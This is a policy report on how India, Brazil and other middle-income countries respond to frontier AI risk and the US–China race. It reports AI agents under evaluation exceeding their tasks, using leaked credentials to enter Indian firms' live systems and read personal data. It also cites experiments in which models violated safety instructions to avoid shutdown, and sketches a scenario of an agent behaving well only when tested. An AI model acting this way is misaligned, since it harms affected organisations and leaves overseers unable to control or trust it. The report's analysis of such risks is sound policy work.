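# Middle-income countries, frontier AI safety and the US–China race

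## The countries, the race and the risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico are middle-income countries that build no frontier models, although their people, firms and ministries use them. Their governments have mostly treated AI as a development issue, focusing on who gets the computing power, whose languages the software can handle and where the jobs go. They also have to decide how much weight to give the less familiar worry that a frontier model could contribute to mass deaths or escape human control.

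### Which countries

Every July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous calendar year. The thresholds below, from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply until the end of June 2027.

| Income group | GNI per person in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Ethiopia, Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria |
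| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, Vietnam, China |
| High | More than $14,375 | Canada, France, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United States |

Vietnam has just joined the upper-middle-income group. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes the move to exports, which grew by more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025. Five other economies moved up a group at the same time, and none moved down. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and South Africa were already upper-middle-income on the previous year's World Bank list and remain so. India, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income, according to *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), a copy of the July list.

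The upper limit of the middle-income range is about twelve times the lower one, so the label covers countries with very different budgets, such as Malaysia and Kenya. China is also in the upper-middle group, which shows that income per person does not determine who can build frontier AI. This report does not count China among the countries whose choices it examines, because China is one of the two contestants in the race.

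"Middle power" is a different idea from "middle-income country". Scholars of international relations use it for states that rank below the great powers, but they have never agreed on the criteria. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criteria proposed, which include material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and whether a state describes itself as a middle power.

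Writers on AI have borrowed the term and narrowed it. The policy writer Anton Leicht applied it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues thought this left out too much, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil is legislating ahead of several G7 members. They define an AI middle power, regardless of wealth, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Canada and France are borderline cases, because Cohere and Mistral AI train general-purpose models there, though with less estimated computing power than frontier models. Each of these jurisdictions must govern models made by "companies it cannot license or tax".

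### What frontier systems can do

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Which of these models count as frontier models is partly a matter of convention. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computation used in training gives regulators only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

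The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its forty members include scientists from India, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Mexico, who serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel says the best models answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures run only to May, so they are better read as a minimum for late 2026.

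A model can score well on a test because it has memorised the answers, which is one of several reasons for caution that the panel lists. The growth of AI agents is harder to dismiss than test scores. These systems plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. One study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four to seven months. Agents remain unreliable on complex projects with many steps, and models still perform much worse in most of the world's languages than in English.

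### Catastrophic and existential risk

In this field, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the failure of critical systems, from either the misuse or the malfunction of AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals and payment systems for a month would be catastrophic but not existential.

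That attack also illustrates how misuse could happen. A model finds an unknown flaw in software that power companies, banks and hospitals all use. An attacker obtains the model, gets past its safeguards, or waits for a similarly skilled open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The attacker then uses the model to write working attack code and targets every machine whose owner has not yet installed a fix.

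The evidence for the first step, AI finding serious software flaws, is strong. The panel reports that in spring 2026 a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, many of them found by AI, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders can use AI to find flaws, as the Firefox developers did, but criminals already use it to help with cyberattacks. The collapse of a national system is still a projection, and much depends on how quickly owners patch their machines. The panel is even less sure about biological weapons. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that researchers poorly understand the extent of the danger.

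Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. It can happen without an attacker. Suppose a developer trains an agent to finish long tasks without supervision, and the training also teaches it that forbidden shortcuts sometimes work. If the agent can tell a test from real use, it may behave well during the tests and pass them. The developer then releases it, gives it access to more systems, and sets it to work on the next generation of models. Its faults pass into successors that are more capable than the people checking them, and at some point people try to correct or stop the system and fail. If they could never recover control, the result would be an existential catastrophe.

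Researchers have observed parts of this sequence separately. The panel cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and studies showing that models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. AI developers reportedly use AI to produce 75% of their new code. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, all disclosed that agents under test had acted without permission against real people or computer systems. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and its last steps are the most speculative. Still, the panel found that no reliable method currently exists for retaining control over highly autonomous systems. One of its co-chairs, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, went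 further in a United Nations press release, calling the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high.

### Why a race could make this worse

People call the contest between the United States and China a race because the two are far ahead of everyone else and each sees value in leading the other, although nobody has agreed on where the finishing line would be. By the panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The prize is partly commercial and partly military, but the panel does not examine military uses because its mandate excludes them. An early lead could also grow, since access to frontier models increasingly helps a company build the next ones.

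The argument that racing erodes safety is about incentives. A company that delays a release to test it bears the full cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a last round of tests would earn a developer $10 billion and add a 1% chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if only 5% of the damage would fall on the developer, its own expected loss is $5 billion, so it can still expect to gain $5 billion by skipping the tests.

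Rivalry adds to this pressure in two ways. It raises the gain from going fast, because a close competitor may take the market or the strategic advantage during the pause. It also lowers what caution can achieve, because the competitor may release a similar model without the tests. Even a government that looked past its own companies' profits might reason this way about the other government. Part of the 95% of the damage that the developer ignores in the example falls on countries that have no part in the decision. Vashistha (2026) makes this complaint in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, arguing that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test the technology.

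The panel accepts the basic mechanism. It describes a "race to the bottom" that arises from pure competition between corporations and countries, and suggests that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could avoid it. In a joint message reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, its co-chairs said more bluntly that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks". Neither statement measures how much safety work competition has displaced. Competition evidently does not always override safety, since in 2026 developers gave only selected organisations access to their strongest cyber models. But the companies set the thresholds for such restraint themselves and no outside body verifies them, so a rival has little reason to trust that the restraint is real.

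### Where the computing power is

The lead that the United States and China have over other countries is easiest to measure in compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is in the rest of the world.

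The panel dates these shares to 2025 and takes them from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which assembled a dataset of 500 machines. Epoch AI's online version of the study estimates that the dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. It also distinguishes where machines are located from who uses them, since a start-up in Bangalore can rent chips in Virginia, and a data centre in Malaysia may serve customers abroad. Epoch AI, the research organisation that hosts the data, has since retired the dataset. It considered the overall distribution broadly representative but warned that country shares could change dramatically.

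Later spending gives little reason to think the American share has collapsed. The panel expects five American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to invest about $770 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as the rest of the world combined. The 75–15–10 split is therefore a fair rough estimate, but it isn't precise enough to settle differences of a few percentage points.

Middle-income countries other than China are in a weaker position than the 10% suggests, because they share it with Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and every other rich country outside the United States. Catching up is also getting more expensive. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, Colossus, owned by the American company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth $7 billion, and drew as much power as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of such machines doubled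 every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year. Even with enough money, these countries would still depend on a few suppliers, because a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the chip supply chain: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in advanced manufacturing, and ASML in the lithography machines used for that manufacturing.

### What the governments are doing

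The national strategies have much in common. Governments buy or subsidise compute, collect data, fund models that work in local languages, train specialists and support start-ups. They often call this sovereign AI, meaning AI models, data and compute that a state owns, controls or can keep using if foreign suppliers withdraw. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, getting a fair share of the benefits is the more pressing half of AI policy. They have good reasons, since commercial models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The panel gives the example of Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Many programmes start from foreign open-weight models, which a supplier cannot withdraw once a country has a copy and which let sensitive data stay in the country.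 How far these programmes reduce dependence is a separate question, and their budgets vary enormously.

A local-language model does not make American or Chinese frontier models any safer. Middle-income governments disagree, in national policy, at the international AI summits and at the United Nations, about how to respond to the risks from those models. Some want to build their own industry before taking on heavy safety duties, while others hope for common rules or want the capacity to test foreign models. Proposals also include a coalition to restrain the race and bargains to secure access to the technology it produces. Both leading powers are seeking partners, the United States through the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica and China through the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

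## India's case for building first

India wants to build up its own AI industry before it takes on heavy safety duties. It stated that position most plainly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for a slower pace at the frontier. When reporters asked whether India might slow down too, unnamed sources in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) replied that the country is "not at the frontier end of it" and so has no reason to pause its research. They said that safety concerns the government, but that the problem lies with frontier models (Press Trust of India, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, Business Standard, 2026).

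Unnamed sources cannot commit a government, but what these sources said was close to published policy and did not contradict their minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. Four days earlier, he had said that regulation has a role in every new technology, and that people find it harder to imagine how to keep AI safe than a physical technology such as nuclear power.

### The argument in steps

The remarks of the ministry sources, Indian analysts and company founders add up to an argument with four premises:

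1. The catastrophic risks behind the calls for a slowdown come from frontier models.
2. India builds applications and smaller models, not frontier ones.
3. If India held back alone, foreign companies would go on selling AI to Indian customers.
4. Slow adoption has costs of its own, and poorer workers and small firms would bear many of them.

If all four hold, a pause at home would buy almost no safety and cost a good deal.

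The claims about frontier models are largely sound. Loss of control requires an agent that can work for long stretches without supervision, and a crop-advice service in Marathi falls far short of that. India's computing resources are also modest. By July 2026 the national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had allocated 9.3 million chip-hours, about what the 200,000 chips of the American supercomputer Colossus could supply in two days. But the start-up Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model, so India may not stay this far from the frontier.

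Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian policy institute, argues in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that India imports its frontier AI from foreign companies, so restraint at home would only keep Indian firms and workers from sharing in the gains. He thinks informal and small businesses would lose most, and that the risk for most of the workforce is "too little diffusion, not too much".

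The commercial pressure is strongest in IT services. India's IT and business-process industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and multinational companies also employ about 2.36 million people in their own technology and operations centres there. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that clients already expect faster work at lower cost. If an Indian provider falls behind, the client can move the work to a foreign competitor that automates faster, bring it back in-house or hand it to a software platform.

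Ghosh acknowledges that fast adoption also has drawbacks. The industry has long hired graduates in large numbers for testing, support and basic coding, and taught them more complex work on the job. AI-heavy projects now use smaller teams, and campus hiring has shrunk. A general slowdown in India would not save those jobs if the clients then went elsewhere. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the training firm AI&Beyond, proposes slowing deployment only where errors could permanently harm people, as in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance. His list is good for protecting individuals, but it doesn't address frontier risk.

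The danger of AI can also be a reason to build it. In *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, Kumari reports that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar sees AI as a "weapon system" that rogue actors could use, and thinks India should therefore speed up and build a domestic layer of cyber defence. If dangerous models are coming whatever India does, it will need engineers who can detect and test them. Kumar has an interest here, since the IndiaAI Mission supports Sarvam's models, but he could still be right. A stronger objection is that defenders with so little compute might not be able to keep up with attackers who have frontier models.

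### Loss of control in the 2025 Guidelines

India accepts that people could lose control of AI systems. Its main text on AI governance is MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The committee notes that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in fields such as scientific research within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance.

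The committee takes a permissive approach to regulating AI. Its framework has seven principles, or sutras, adapted from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the risks. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, some of which may become binding as the industry matures, and advises regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they prove necessary.

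The framework also calls for sectoral regulators to govern AI applications and leave the underlying technology alone. This matters for frontier risk because, although the Reserve Bank can tell a bank how to use a model, the framework gives nobody the job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

The committee still names loss of control as one of six categories of risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It warns that advanced systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that amplify security threats. It says people should be able to review and override a system's output at critical decision points, before it does harm. For systems that act too fast for this, such as algorithmic trading, it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits. For critical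 sectors, it also suggests regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting.

These are reasonable precautions for a power company or a stock exchange. But they don't include a test of whether operators can stop a system. A circuit breaker is useful only if the system can't get round it, and the shutdown experiments that the UN panel cites give some reason to think it could. The remedies also apply at the point of use, so a reviewer in Mumbai can reject a bad output but can't correct a fault that the model acquired during training in California.

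The committee's standard of evidence creates another difficulty. The committee tells regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and wants an India-specific risk framework based on recorded harms. A national incident database would supply the records, and organisations could report to it without fear of penalties. This should work well for deepfakes and fraud, which happen every day. But the database would have no records of a catastrophe that has never happened, so it could provide warning only if somebody noticed and reported near misses.

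Ministers have described the Guidelines in stronger terms than the text supports. In December 2025 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that the Guidelines do not permit unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). But the committee made recommendations, which do not prohibit anything by themselves. The government's own summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists mandatory human oversight in critical sectors among the measures the committee "further recommends", separately from existing safeguards.

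### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would incubate it as a hub, and universities and companies would join for individual projects. Under the Guidelines, the institute tests and evaluates AI systems, studies emerging risks, drafts standards, trains officials and advises policymakers and industry. It also represents India in the international network of such institutes.

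MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) records that, before the launch, the MP Derek O'Brien asked the government whether it meant the institute to be an adviser rather than a regulator. The functions the committee later listed are advisory. They do not include the power to block a model, require a developer to submit one for testing, or impose fines, and enforcement stays with the sectoral regulators. The technical work the committee names is mostly on bias, privacy, explainability and machine unlearning (making a model forget part of what it has learned). The committee does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, though the institute's duty to study emerging risks is broad enough to cover them.

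The institute's funding is harder to trace. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), a think tank's budget analysis, shows only a single line for the whole Mission, so the institute's share can't be worked out from it. The Mission was allocated ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion) for 2026–27, after the government cut the previous year's ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. The institute's share is unlikely to be large, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* puts compute at over 40% of the Mission's spending and describes funding for governance frameworks as limited. The institute has also kept a low profile. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) said it was working on safety and trust, yet Kumari was still calling it a proposed body in late September.

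### Incident reporting since September

The ministry sources' one concrete promise was that the government was now tightening the deadlines for cyber incident reports and the rules on what they must contain. They said organisations' existing duty to report such incidents covers AI agents that go beyond their tasks. The duty dates from 2022, when the national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), ordered organisations to report specified incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days.

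In April 2026 CERT-In issued an advisory titled "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". In May it published a blueprint for defending digital infrastructure, whose recommendations include emergency shutdown mechanisms for AI agents, according to the legal site Mondaq. In July Prasada told the lower house that AI might increase "systemic cyber risks", according to *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). So the government had recognised for months that frontier models could endanger Indian systems when its sources described them as an issue for those who build them.

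Three weeks after those remarks, on 15 October, CERT-In documented cases of this danger. It disclosed in its *Advisories*, in an entry rated critical, that AI agents under evaluation had exceeded their tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents found login details in places such as public code repositories and used them to read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations noticed. CERT-In learned of the cases from the developers, who had reviewed their own tests.

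A senior official attributed the models to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*. In one case, an agent doing research with information from an American company reached sensitive data at a Noida IT firm that had once done backend work for that company. CERT-In's preliminary view was that the damage was fairly limited because the developers raised the alarm in time.

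Better security at home would have prevented much of the harm from these intrusions, which exploited ordinary weaknesses such as passwords in plain text. That is roughly what Pratyush Kumar wants India to invest in, so the intrusions do not refute the case for building first. But they do show that frontier models can get inside the systems of a country's companies even when the country is far from the frontier and nobody there chose to deploy them. CERT-In also found criminals attacking Indian firms with agent tools that anyone can download for free, which cut the time from break-in to final damage from days to a few hours.

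On 4 November CERT-In published 107 pages of guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that the guidelines cover foreign companies with Indian users as well as organisations in India. Organisations sort their own systems into four tiers of risk, and the outside auditor, if there is one, checks that rating. Low-risk systems need only an internal review, so an outside auditor may never check a system that its owner rates low-risk. Critical systems need independent audits, continuous monitoring and a simulated attack every year.

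One provision goes further than the 2025 Guidelines did. A system's tier, which affects how closely auditors examine it, normally depends on a score across eight factors, including autonomy and the scale of possible harm. But The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) explains that a system can move to a higher tier, whatever its score, if its operators cannot reliably stop it, roll it back or put it into a safe state.

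The legal force of these measures is doubtful. The document names no legal basis, starting date or penalty, and its six-hour reporting deadline is the 2022 rule applied to AI. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a cybersecurity specialist, argues in *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* (The Quint) that the document's "teeth are borrowed". Early in 2023, months after the six-hour rule took effect, only 15 entities had reported incidents on time. He also points out that the six hours start when an organisation notices an incident, which none of October's victims did. He wants CERT-In to issue binding directions for high-risk and critical systems, and the financial and telecoms regulators to impose the audits on their own sectors. Even then, an audit would probably not cover a model that a foreign laboratory is still testing.

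### Does distance from the frontier justify silence?

Some Indian commentators think the government has drawn the wrong conclusion from its position. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) says he thinks India should have used its position as chair of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, to press for a pause. India had just hosted the group's leaders, and he writes that their declaration recognised the risks of AI but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

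MK distrusts forecasts of extinction and bases his case on what has already gone wrong. For instance, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is a low rate, about one run in 47,000, but developers carry out a great many runs. MK proposes a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies with access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger further tests or a halt, and set a fixed date for reviewing the agreement. India would have to pair these measures with wider access to computing and local-language systems, since otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

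In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), Ajay Kumar takes the extinction warnings more seriously but does not expect AI's advance to stop. He sees two dangers, superintelligence itself and its concentration in two countries, and argues that India cannot be a bystander to either. He wants rules that become stricter as a model grows more capable, much as laboratories take stronger precautions with more dangerous pathogens. This directly challenges the policy of regulating only applications. In his example, a customer-service system gains the ability to find and correct errors in an organisation on its own, which changes its risks even though its official use stays the same. He also wants India to lead countries outside the US–China axis in sharing information and developing technical verification.

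Neither man asks India to stop its own research, so the ministry's answer doesn't address their argument. That India is "not at the frontier" is a good reason to think an Indian pause would achieve little, but it has no bearing on what India should say to the countries and companies that are. The ministry sources said the problem lay with frontier models, which is if anything a reason for India to care how others develop them, but in those remarks they took no position on whether American or Chinese developers should slow down.

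A pause in training stronger models would leave Indian firms free to spread existing ones, so the harm from slow adoption is no reason for India to stay silent on frontier safety either. A pause might even help India catch up, and Kumari suggests using a period of slower frontier development to expand compute and strengthen security.

India may have other reasons to keep quiet. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and wants India to avoid being locked into the US–China rivalry. The Trump administration opposes a halt, and India joined its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, in February. Officials may also fear that limits written for today's leading AI developers would one day bind Indian ones. These considerations are serious, but they concern leverage, diplomacy and fairness, and India's distance from the frontier doesn't settle them.

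India's distance from the frontier makes its calls for restraint less credible. Washington and Beijing could discount them because India has no frontier models of its own to restrain. India could reply by accepting the same capability thresholds for its own models, which would require almost no sacrifice until those models approached the thresholds.

India could also ask for much less than a pause, such as requiring frontier developers to notify any country whose systems their agents enter, which would not slow any Indian project. CERT-In heard about the October intrusions only because the developers chose to tell it.

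## Brazil, BRICS and the case for UN rules

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, sees the concentration of AI in a few hands as a grave danger in itself. He wants governments to respond with national laws and with rules made at the United Nations. Like India's ministers, he also wants a domestic AI industry, and his government launched an AI investment plan in 2025. But he doesn't ask for regulation to wait until that industry has grown.

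### Concentrated power as a risk

Lula set out his case at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Brasil 247's *Lula alerta para risco de dominação na Cúpula sobre Inteligência Artificial* reports that he said a few conglomerates hold the computing infrastructure and the data. He said they take information from citizens, companies and governments without returning equivalent income to the places it came from. He added that billions of people are still offline and that hundreds of millions may lack electricity even in 2030. When so few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, he said, the right word is "domination" rather than innovation. He had made the same argument at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, saying that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", as D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

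Part of this complaint is about money, and a fairer split of the income from AI would help Brazil without making any model safer. Lula's complaint about who decides is closer to the problem of catastrophic risk, since people outside the race share its dangers but have no say in it. Concentration could also lead to disaster without any system escaping control, if one company or state gained a large enough lead to impose its terms on everyone else permanently.

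Spreading the technology wouldn't solve this by itself. Ten frontier developers could race harder than five, and each would have the same reasons to skip safety tests. So the argument only works with common rules as well as wider access, which is why Lula keeps returning to the UN.

Lula made the link to the race himself at the General Assembly in September 2026. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be an unforgivable historic omission, and accused a handful of "techno-oligarchs" of promoting a race without ethical brakes, with no regard for the UN or its scientific panel (*Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*, Veja). According to Infobae's *Lula acusa a los "tecnoligarcas" de promover una "carrera sin frenos éticos"* (2026), he also accused them of leaving families with the impossible task of confronting the algorithms, and pointed to a new Brazilian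 law protecting minors online. Donald Trump took a very different view of AI regulation in his own speech to the Assembly, according to Pizarro's *Lula x Trump* (2026).

### Extinction and loss of control

In June 2026, at a ceremony to restart work on a fertiliser plant belonging to the state-controlled oil company Petrobras, Lula called AI a "monster" that would escape human understanding and regulate itself. He said that AI would soon no longer need human beings, who would then be losing control of something they had created. *Lula alerta para risco da IA* (Emilio, 2026) quotes him presenting this as his intuition. He did not explain how it would happen, and his answer was to prefer human intelligence, with its feeling and solidarity, to algorithms. His remarks included no test or limit that a government could adopt.

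The destructive uses of AI that Lula listed in New Delhi mostly already harm people, such as disinformation, child pornography and violence against women, although he also named autonomous weapons. Emilio does not quote him predicting extinction. Lula used the word "extinction" at the General Assembly in September, but he was talking about threats against civilisations in the Middle East.

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the AI bill in Brazil's lower house, has raised the same worry more soberly. In November 2026 he said that leaders of large AI companies had themselves voiced concern about the "risk of loss of control", and that companies sometimes struggle to control their own systems. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reports that he wants flexible rules that Congress or regulators can update often, because ordinary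 legislation can't keep up with the technology.

Shortly before the leaders met in September, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named three existential threats: AI out of control, the climate crisis and deepening inequality (Correio Braziliense's *ONU pede aliança sobre segurança da inteligência artificial* (2026)). This suits Brazil, since it lets a government worry about runaway AI and unequal access together. But inequality is an existential risk in the sense used here only if it becomes permanent and takes away humanity's control over its future. Most of the problems Lula complains about are serious but don't meet that definition. They also need different remedies. Cheaper access to models would narrow a gap in income, but a developer that can't shut down its own system needs technical safeguards.

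### What Brazil's AI bill would do

Brazil's main attempt to put its approach into law is bill PL 2338/2023, known as the Marco Legal (legal framework) for AI. Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it when he was president of the Senate. It would sort AI systems by their risk to human life and fundamental rights, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

Systems in the highest tier, "excessive risk", would be illegal. Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* lists autonomous weapons, systems for making and spreading child sexual abuse material, and systems for assessing personality or behaviour to predict crimes.

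High-risk systems would stay legal but come with more duties. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) contrasts a tool that organises a company's internal documents with one that selects job candidates or approves loans. Before using a high-risk hiring system, a company might have to study the likely consequences, including discrimination, security problems and privacy breaches. Later it might have to show what data the system used and how it reached a decision. Developers, suppliers and the companies that use a system would share responsibility. A competent authority would enforce the rules, and a companion government bill would set up a national system for AI regulation and governance, known as SIA (Jornal Empresas & Negócios, 2026).

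The version the Senate passed would also require developers of general-purpose and generative models to make a preliminary assessment of the risks, including "systemic risk". The senators defined this as significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights. A developer that found such a risk would have to document its tests and the dangers it could not remove before putting the system on the market.

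This would go further than India's policy of regulating applications, because duties would apply to a general-purpose model before anyone had chosen a use for it. A model that helped people make biological weapons should count as a systemic risk, since life is a fundamental right. Loss of control is harder to fit into this framework because, even if an evaluator found that an agent resists shutdown, the regulator would have to show how that could harm somebody's rights. The developer would also make the first assessment itself.

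The larger gap is in timing, because duties that begin when a company brings a model to the Brazilian market don't cover a model it is still training or testing abroad. The agents that entered Indian companies' systems in 2026 were under evaluation at the time, so a Brazilian law of this kind would probably not have applied to them either.

### Where the bill stands

Brazil had no general AI law as of November 2026. The Senate approved a bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not. Some accounts, including one from July 2026, wrongly say that Brazil had already passed the law, which is an easy mistake to make. Exame, for example, called the bill a "new law" in a June headline but explained in the article that it was still pending. Schwab and colleagues correctly listed it as unenacted on 30 July in their comparison of twenty jurisdictions.

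The parties in the Senate reached a deal after nearly 200 amendments, and the committee approved the text without a roll call. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee of deputies then held twelve public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

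The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, promised in May 2026 that deputies would vote within the year. He expected Ribeiro's report on 9 June and said Parliament could not delay any longer, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta; expectativa é apresentar o relatório*. On 9 June he postponed the vote because the text wasn't ready and he wanted to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An amended bill has to go back to the Senate, so agreeing the changes with senators in advance could save months. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

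On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. On 11 November, Ribeiro was still calling regulation the country's "great challenge". To become law, the bill would need a vote in the Chamber, another in the Senate if deputies amend the text, and the president's signature.

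It is uncertain what deputies will change. Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* attributes the delay to disagreement over parts of the Senate's text. It also quotes Alisson Possa, who teaches digital law at Ibmec Brasília and wants incentives for Brazilian technology alongside the rules, so that global companies can't use regulation to keep local rivals out.

One of the attached proposals, PL 762/2026, would concentrate on sectors where a mistake can endanger lives, rights or essential services. Diniz and Redondo (2026), in *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*, present it as the main alternative to the Senate's general framework. They open with a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, in which an algorithm with human review found 29% more cancers than two radiologists. They also cite sixteen cases of sexual deepfakes made in Brazilian schools,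 with at least 72 victims. Deputies hear about these benefits and harms from voters, and a sector-based law could deal with many of them. But replacing the general framework with such a law could weaken protection against frontier risk. A power company would have duties when it used a dangerous model, but the developer might have none until someone used the model in a regulated sector.

### What the BRICS leaders agreed

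Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025 and used the Rio summit to win support for its approach. Several of the countries this report covers are BRICS members or partners. In their Rio declaration, the group's leaders welcomed Indonesia, which had joined Brazil, India and South Africa as a member, and named Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam among the new partner countries (BRICS, 2025).

The leaders of BRICS also issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They want the UN at the centre of international governance, with a real role for developing countries in its decisions, and they assert each country's right to make its own AI rules. They also want access to AI technology and "critical components", which in practice must include chips, along with finance and skills for low- and middle-income countries. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*,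 highlights their support for open-source development and global technology sharing.

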